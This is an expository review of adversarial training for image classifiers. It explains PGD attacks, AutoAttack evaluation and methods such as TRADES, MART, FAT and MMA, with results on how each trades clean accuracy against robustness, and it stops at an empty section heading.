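# Reducing the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training: methods and the evidence for their gains

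## Adversarial training and its cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool by training it on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes, instead of on the originals. The method is among the most effective known defences, but the model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the same network would after normal training. In a standard experiment, clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, falls from about 93% to about 83%. Much research tries to recover some of those ten points without giving up the protection.

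### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda, which the classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds a faint, calculated pattern of noise.

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one raw score, or logit, per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function converts the logits into positive class probabilities that sum to one, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. A decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where two classes tie for the highest probability. The attack changes the prediction by moving the image a small step across this boundary.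 Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is small when the true class $y$ has a probability near one. Several methods for reducing the drop in clean accuracy also use the KL divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, which measures how far a distribution $q$ departs from a distribution $p$ and is zero when the two are equal.

"Slightly" needs a definition, because an attacker with no limits can always succeed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that anyone free to shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice, each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, and all of them may change at once. The usual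 budget on small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps up or down on the 0 to 255 scale for colour values. The $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the overall length of the change across all pixels.

### How a PGD attack proceeds

Within that budget the attacker looks for the change that raises the model's loss the most. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search. The attacker needs the network's weights, which makes PGD a white-box attack, and begins by adding a small random perturbation to the image. The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, whether a rise or a fall would make the model more wrong. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, then cuts back any value that has left the permitted range. Repeating this gives

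$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the cutting back, which is the "projection" of the name.

If a pixel has a value of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, the attack can change the value to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection trims to 108. PGD-10 takes ten such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

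This search may not find the worst perturbation allowed, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget for each of several test images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which made PGD a reasonable attack to train against.

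### The min-max objective and PGD-AT

Ordinary training picks the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find the weights $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

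PGD-AT, the plainest form of adversarial training and the baseline for nearly everything that followed, solves the two problems in alternation. In one training step on the CIFAR-10 images, with the settings of the 2017 paper, the trainer:

1. draws a batch of labelled images and adds a random perturbation to each, within a budget of 8;
2. holds the weights fixed and runs seven PGD steps of size 2 on every image in the batch;
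3. feeds the attacked images to the network with their true labels and computes the cross-entropy;
4. updates the weights by stochastic gradient descent to lower that loss.

Each time an image recurs in training, the attack starts from a new random point and the weights have changed, so the perturbation is different. The procedure is slow because seven attack steps and one weight update require eight forward-backward passes through the network, compared with one in normal training.

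The update in step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed data, but the worst perturbation changes with the weights, so the update might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and instead cite as evidence that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

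PGD-AT computes its loss only on attacked images, so the model becomes accurate on clean images as a by-product of fitting their attacked versions. Late in training, the model's accuracy on attacked test images falls while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this effect robust overfitting. Because of it, papers often report the best model saved during training rather than the last one.

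### The usual test bed

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of small images. CIFAR-10, the most common, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes (*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, 2025), so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. CIFAR-100 has similar images in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Accuracy on clean and attacked images is lower for these two than for CIFAR-10 because the model must choose among more classes.

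The networks are mostly residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. ResNet-18 is small, with four stages of two blocks each. PreActResNet-18 is the same size but applies normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design, and WideResNet-34-10 is equally wide but has 34 layers. Wider networks are more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so comparisons between methods mean little unless they use the same network.

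### AutoAttack, and why it replaced PGD as the main test

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a named attack, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Until 2020 most papers relied on PGD or something weaker. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed two ways PGD can fail.

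The fixed step size is one of them. In their tests the loss stopped rising after a few steps at nearly every step size, so that a longer attack was not necessarily a stronger one. The cross-entropy loss causes more serious trouble. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i,$$

and when the model gives the true class a probability very close to one, every coefficient in this expression is close to zero. The computer rounds the gradient to nothing and PGD has no direction to follow. A network can reach that state merely by multiplying its logits by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. One published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, and so looked almost immune. Under the full set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, it kept 40.22%.

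That set is AutoAttack. It contains four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new defence:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
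- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search with a different loss, which aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The first three run for 100 iterations at a time. DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. For a target class $t$ the loss is

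$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2},$$

with $\pi_1, \pi_3, \pi_4$ marking the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the failure just described. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while several later defences reported to be more robust scored far below it.

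Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, which remains the usual benchmark. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says researchers widely consider it the most reliable evaluation. Doing well against AutoAttack does not prove that a model is robust. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and the leaderboard also invites attacks designed against particular models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that at 8/255 AutoAttack alters images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

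### The size of the cost

Normal training gives high clean accuracy but very little robustness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.3. Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but loses some clean accuracy.

Two recent papers provide figures for comparing adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reran PGD-AT three times on each dataset and network as a baseline for their proposed method, RAAT. They kept the saved model with the highest PGD-10 accuracy from each run and averaged the results. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the clean accuracy of normally trained networks of the same designs.

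| Dataset | Network | Normal training: clean (Bunzel) | PGD-AT: clean (Wang and colleagues) | PGD-AT: PGD-10 | PGD-AT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.02% | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | – | 56.56% | 29.27% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 80.75% | 59.95% | 32.18% | 27.27% |
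| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | – | 46.32% | 21.75% | 17.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 47.79% | 23.97% | 20.00% |

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about ten points. This figure is approximate because the normally trained and adversarially trained networks come from different code with different training settings. Of the 10,000 test images, the PGD-AT model classifies about 8,290 correctly when they are clean, and about 4,670 of those are still classified correctly under AutoAttack. The remaining 3,620, or 36% of the test set, are the boundary error, the images that the model classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies when attacked. The wider network loses about 8.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 21 on CIFAR-100.

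Bunzel found a similar pattern across the RobustBench leaderboard. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 are on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean data than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and the corresponding gap for CIFAR-100 is 17.47 points. For pairs with exactly the same design, the average gaps are 7.92 and 13.96 points. The CIFAR-10 gap is smaller than the ten points for ResNet-18, but this does not show that better training methods narrowed it, because the leaderboard includes much larger networks and models trained on extra data. Bunzel's main complaint is that robustness papers hardly ever report the normally trained figure, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten.

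Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and whether it has to, and five views guide the attempts to reduce the loss. Some researchers argue that the training objective should weigh clean error and boundary error as separate terms. A second group changes how strongly training attacks examples near the decision boundary, or how much those examples count. A third uses consistency regularisation, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on related versions of the same image. A fourth separates clean and adversarial learning, believing that the two interfere with each other inside one network. A fifth attributes most of the reported gains to the training recipe: when training stops, how the learning rate falls, and whether the final model averages its weights over many steps.

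## The view that clean and robust error should be weighed separately: TRADES and MART

PGD-AT computes its loss only on attacked images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. A trainer who wants to lose less can shrink the perturbation budget, but cannot change the balance at the same budget. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) added such a setting in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their method, TRADES, trains the model to classify the clean image correctly and adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for any change that an attack causes in the model's output. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) reworked the penalty so that it falls mostly on images the model gets wrong. They called their method MART, for misclassification-aware adversarial training. Both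 methods are still used as baselines, including in the 2026 paper on RAAT by Wang, Ye and colleagues, which lists them beside PGD-AT.

### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error, the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack, includes natural error as well as boundary error. Natural error is the share that the model misclassifies even without an attack. No image falls under both, so the two add up to the total:

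$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly when they are clean and 50 correctly under attack, its natural error is 20. Its boundary error, the number of images it gets right when clean but wrong under attack, is 30, and its robust error is the sum, 50. A second model that classifies 90 correctly when clean and 50 under attack has a natural error of 10 and a boundary error of 40. The two models have the same robust error, but the second makes half as many mistakes on clean images. If a trainer counts each boundary error as half a mistake, the first model scores 35 and the second 30, so the second is preferred because its score is lower. If each boundary error counts double, the scores are 80 and 90, and the first is preferred.

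Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which a classifier's natural and robust error can differ as much as possible. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes that alternate between two classes, and each stripe is as wide as the perturbation budget. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible on this data. Which classifier is better depends on the weight given to boundary error.

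### The upper bound and its limits

Training by gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors directly, because the count stays flat until a prediction flips. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a smoother quantity that is always at least as large as the robust error. Their theory covers two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a network that outputs a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is the prediction. They replace each error count with a surrogate loss $\phi$, which must be classification-calibrated: whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best available score. The hinge loss, $\max(1 - a, 0)$, meets this condition, and so does the logistic loss. If $\phi$ is also non-negative and at least 1 at zero, then

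$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big).$$

The left side is the gap between the model's robust error and $\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}$, the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the model's average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The final term is a surrogate for boundary error. When the clean and attacked predictions disagree, the product $f(x')f(x)$ is negative and $\phi$ is large. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the scale.

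The inequality holds for every data distribution and every classifier, so a classifier with a small right-hand side has a robust error close to the best natural error. For some distributions, however, no classifier can make the right-hand side small. In the striped example, the best natural error is zero and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, so the right-hand side is always at least one half.

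Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound of this form could hold for all distributions. The proof needs only one case in which the two sides are nearly equal. Their case has two possible inputs and a classifier that gives both the same answer. This classifier has no boundary error, so the case is a poor guide to image classifiers. When they tested the bound on handwritten 1s and 3s from MNIST, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the right-hand side was roughly twice the left.

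The theorem differs from the practical training method in several more ways. It covers only two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten, and Zhang and colleagues call their extension to more classes a heuristic. It also describes average error over the whole population of possible images, not over a finite training set, and assumes that the attacker finds the true worst perturbation. For simplicity, the practical loss omits $\psi^{-1}$ and moves $\lambda$ from inside the surrogate loss to outside it, where it becomes a plain weight. The theorem gives a reason to try the TRADES loss but does not certify the robustness of a deep network trained with it.

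### The TRADES loss and its attack

In the form now in common use, the loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the class probabilities for the clean and the attacked image, and $\beta$ equals $1/\lambda$. The cross-entropy, CE, asks for the right answer on the clean image. The KL divergence asks for the attacked output to match the clean one, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

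Suppose there are two classes, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image, and the attack lowers it to 0.4. The clean cross-entropy is 0.22 and the KL divergence is 0.33. With $\beta = 6$, the total loss is 2.23, and about nine tenths of it comes from the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the total is 0.56. The PGD-AT loss would be 0.92 because it depends only on the attacked probability of 0.4.

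TRADES also differs from PGD-AT in the attack it uses during training. PGD-AT raises the cross-entropy against the true label, which pushes the image towards a wrong answer. TRADES doesn't use the true label in its attack. It takes signed gradient steps that raise the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The attack cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero and so its gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 experiments then used ten steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

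Because the penalty needs no labels, a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images. Nafez, Poulaei and colleagues (2025) use the same property in *FrameShield*, which detects unusual events in surveillance video. Their training data has labels for whole videos but not for individual frames, so they propose perturbing each frame to push the output away from the model's own prediction, and they cite the TRADES bound as justification.

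### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of $\beta$ and attacked each model with PGD-20. The last column of the table is the difference between each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Boundary error (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
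| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 44.13% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 42.94% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Across the ten models, each increase in $\beta$ lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost steadily shrinks. The gain is about 4.2 points between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, about 1.1 points between 1 and 5, and only a third of a point on the last step, from 4 to 5. Boundary error still falls in that last step, but the rise in natural error cancels most of the benefit.

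On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under a 40-step attack from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because classifying digits is an easier task. On their code page, they recommend values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10 and note that larger values make the model more robust but less accurate.

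A curve like this shows how much clean accuracy is lost for a given amount of robustness under TRADES. The curve alone cannot show that TRADES is better than PGD-AT, because that requires comparing the TRADES models with a PGD-AT model on the same network.

### The original comparison with PGD-AT

Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 and two settings of $\beta$ for that comparison. They reimplemented the earlier method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which penalises the difference between the attacked output and the true label, whereas TRADES penalises the difference between the attacked and clean outputs.

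| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At $\beta = 1$, TRADES had 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 2.1 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT. At $\beta = 6$, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than PGD-AT's and its robust accuracy 9.6 points higher. Most later papers quote the $\beta = 6$ model, which makes TRADES look like a method that sacrifices some clean accuracy for robustness. The $\beta = 1$ model is the relevant one for recovering clean accuracy, but its gains over PGD-AT are much smaller than the 9.6 points at $\beta = 6$.

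Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 hardly changed the robust accuracy of the $\beta = 6$ model, which was still 56.43%. Other kinds of attack lowered it more after Zhang and colleagues published the model and invited others to break it. Their code page lists 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.92% under the best submitted attack. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the lead of TRADES over PGD-AT shrank only slightly, to nine points. TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers saw only the predicted labels for Tiny-ImageNet images. On average, attackers needed changes 11.41% larger in the $\ell_2$ norm to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

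Two later findings weaken this evidence. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that PGD-AT achieves much the same gains if training stops early. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* calls this result somewhat striking, since the TRADES code also stops early. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES sometimes produces a model that looks more robust than it is. The same happened with logit pairing, an older and now abandoned technique that also pulls clean and attacked outputs together.

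### When the clean prediction is wrong

The KL term in TRADES applies to every training image, including those the model misclassifies before any attack. If the clean and attacked outputs for such an image agree, they agree on a wrong answer.

This comes from the proof of the bound. Boundary error covers only images that the model classifies correctly when clean, but the proof drops that condition and counts every image near the decision boundary. In the example of 100 images, suppose that an attacker could also change the prediction on 12 of the 20 misclassified images. The boundary error is still 30, but the quantity that the penalty stands in for is 42. Those 12 images already count as natural errors, so the bound includes them twice. The bound remains valid because double counting only makes it larger, but the training signal on those images is questionable. Since the model's clean output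 on them is wrong, the attack may even find a nearby image that the model classifies correctly, and the KL term then penalises the model for the difference between the two outputs.

The clean cross-entropy pushes the model towards the right label on such images, and if it succeeds, the KL term starts to help. With $\beta = 6$, however, the KL term can have a much stronger effect than the cross-entropy. Nafez and colleagues had a related problem in *FrameShield*. Adversarial training on the model's own frame predictions was ineffective because too many of them were wrong, so they had to add synthetic anomalies with exact labels.

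### The experiments behind MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an altered image that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so strictly speaking a misclassified image has no adversarial examples. Adversarial training perturbs such images anyway. To find out whether they matter, the researchers trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255. The network misclassified 13% of the clean training images. The researchers put these in one group and an equal number of correctly classified images in another, then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time. They measured each network's robustness on test images with PGD-20.

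- Without any attack on the misclassified group during training, robustness fell drastically. Sparing the correctly classified group made only a slight difference.
- With the weak one-step FGSM attack on the misclassified group, robustness hardly changed. The same substitution in the correctly classified group tended to reduce it.
- Adding a KL penalty to the loss for the misclassified group improved robustness significantly. The penalty also helped when applied to the correctly classified group, but less.

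A model therefore needs to train on attacked versions of the images it gets wrong, but the strength of the attack matters little, and the loss applied to them matters much more. The experiment used one small network and measured only robustness, so it does not show how the extra penalty affects clean accuracy.

### The MART loss

MART generates its attacked image $x'$ exactly as PGD-AT does. Its loss is

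$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big),$$

with $\beta$ again for the weight, which Wang, Zou and colleagues call $\lambda$. BCE here stands for boosted cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big).$$

The added logarithm grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. When the true class has a probability of 0.4 on the attacked image, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92. If the strongest wrong class has a probability of 0.3, the boosted loss is 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.28. If it has all of the remaining 0.6, the boosted loss is 1.83. The added term is meant to widen the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong class, because attacked images are harder to separate than clean ones.

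The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ gives more weight to the KL penalty on misclassified images. The penalty is multiplied by 0.1 when the model gives the true class of the clean image a probability of 0.9, and by 0.8 when that probability is 0.2. Wang, Zou and colleagues derived this factor from a rule that applied the penalty only to misclassified images. They replaced the rule with a probability because training cannot directly optimise a yes-or-no condition.

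MART therefore puts more of the agreement penalty on misclassified images, where agreement is harmful according to the objection to TRADES. Wang, Zou and colleagues argue that an image the model misclassifies even when clean may be too hard to learn from its attacked version alone, and that a stable output is a more attainable goal. MART also applies a labelled loss to the attacked image, whereas TRADES applies one only to the clean image, so a MART model cannot lower its total loss much by giving the same wrong answer to both. The MART attack uses the label and always pushes the image away from the true class, so it does not look for nearby images that the model classifies correctly, which the KL term would penalise for disagreeing with the clean prediction.

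This is a reasonable answer for robustness, and the retraining experiment supports it, but it does less for clean accuracy. MART has no cross-entropy term on clean images, which is the only part of TRADES that directly trains the model to classify them correctly. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is a weak substitute, since the model can shrink the penalty by raising the clean probability of the true class, but the model still learns about clean images mostly from their attacked versions, as in PGD-AT. Wang, Zou and colleagues accordingly present MART as a significant improvement in robustness over earlier methods, and do not claim in their summary that it recovers clean accuracy.

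## The view that examples near the decision boundary need different treatment

PGD-AT and TRADES attack every training image with the same budget, and MART changes only how heavily the loss penalises images that the model gets wrong. But among the images that the model classifies correctly, some are misclassified after a perturbation far smaller than the budget, while others are still classified correctly after the full attack. An image's margin is its distance to the decision boundary, and several methods treat images with small margins differently from the rest.

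Researchers disagree about how training should treat examples near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 method RAAT is part of this debate, describe two camps. Friendly Adversarial Training, MMA and HAT reduce the perturbation or the required margin for images near the boundary, on the grounds that fitting strongly attacked versions of them distorts the boundary and lowers clean accuracy. GAIRAT and MAIL give these images more weight because an attacker can change how the model classifies them.

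### Stopping the attack once the label flips

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that PGD often pushes an image much further than necessary. The predicted label of an image close to the boundary may change after three steps of a ten-step attack, and the other seven steps push the image deep into the region of another class. The model must then learn to give the image its original label even though it lies among examples of the other class. To illustrate this, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. The two classes were clearly separate for clean images and heavily mixed for images attacked with PGD-20. They mixed much less when the attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

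Friendly Adversarial Training, or FAT, therefore looks for the mildest perturbation that still fools the model with some confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_k L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho.$$

Under this constraint, the loss for the true label $y$ must exceed the loss for the model's preferred label by at least $\rho$. If no permitted perturbation fools the model, FAT uses the strongest one, as PGD-AT does. The practical version approximates the formula by stopping PGD early. One update works as follows:

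1. Start from the clean image and allow at most $K$ steps.
2. Check the prediction before each step, and take a normal PGD step as long as it is correct.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, take $\tau$ more steps and stop.
4. Train on the resulting image with its true label, using the same cross-entropy as PGD-AT.

With $K = 10$ and $\tau = 1$, an image that the model first misclassifies on the fourth step receives five steps instead of ten. An image that the model already misclassifies when clean receives one step, or none if $\tau = 0$. Setting $\tau = K$ recovers PGD-AT.

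Zhang, Xu and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on robust error. Each misclassified image counts as one error however high its loss, so the bound does not need to use the maximum loss on images the model already misclassifies. This makes it tighter than a bound that always uses the maximum loss, but a tighter bound does not guarantee that training on milder attacks will protect the model from stronger ones.

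In the FAT experiments, raising $\tau$ lowered clean accuracy throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about $\tau = 2$. On WideResNet-32-10, FAT reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for PGD-AT. With TRADES at $\beta = 6$ on WideResNet-34-10, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points, to 86.60%, and lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 0.6 points, to 55.98%. These results suggest that clean accuracy rises by about two points with almost no loss of robust accuracy, but the researchers took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of training the baselines themselves.

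### Giving each image its own budget

FAT uses one perturbation budget for all images but stops its attacks before reaching it. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed budget with a perturbation length for each image. The method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, estimates each image's margin during training and attacks the image with a perturbation of that length.

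Ding and colleagues argue that adversarial training can move the decision boundary closer to an image when the budget exceeds the image's distance from the boundary. Suppose that distance is 2 and the budget is 8. PGD-AT lowers the loss at distance 8, but the boundary may move from 2 to 1 in the process, leaving the image more vulnerable. Lowering the loss exactly at the boundary, with a suitable step size, pushes the boundary away. Ding and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the margin is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the shortest successful perturbation $\delta^*$. Training with a fixed budget smaller than the margin is also safe because it raises a lower bound on the margin, whereas a larger budget raises only an upper bound, which may not help.

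One MMA update has these steps:

1. Divide the batch into images that the model classifies correctly and images that it misclassifies.
2. Run PGD on each correct image, using the perturbation length saved from its last appearance in training.
3. Search along the direction that PGD found, by repeated halving, for the point where the label flips, and save the new length.
4. Keep the attacked image if its margin is below a ceiling $d_{\max}$, and discard it otherwise.
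5. Update the weights to lower

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{3} \sum_{\text{correct}} \mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \tfrac{2}{3} \sum_{\text{correct},\, d < d_{\max}} \mathrm{CE}(x + \delta^*, y).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(x, y)$ is the cross-entropy of the model's output on $x$ with label $y$, and $d$ is the estimated margin. The model trains on misclassified images only in their clean form. MMA attacks images near the boundary more weakly than PGD-AT does, but it can attack images far from the boundary more strongly, since $d_{\max}$ is usually larger than 8/255.

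The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The number after each name is the training budget or $d_{\max}$, in units of 1/255. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, some of which were built on other models.

| Model | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
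| MMA, 20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

With a ceiling of 20, MMA gains 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of robust accuracy over PGD-AT. With a ceiling of 12, it gains 3.5 points of clean accuracy but loses 3.1 points of robust accuracy. The TRADES model that Ding and colleagues downloaded has nearly the same clean accuracy as MMA with a ceiling of 32, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 5.7 points higher. MMA does better at larger attack budgets, which matters if the defender does not know how large the attacks will be.

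The theory also explains a failure of PGD-AT at large budgets. When Ding and colleagues trained at 24/255 from the start, clean accuracy was 10.90%, close to guessing among ten classes. When they increased the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images), clean accuracy reached 58.36%. This supports the claim that perturbations much larger than the margin can ruin training, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is too large for the images nearest the boundary.

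### Limiting the margin with helper examples

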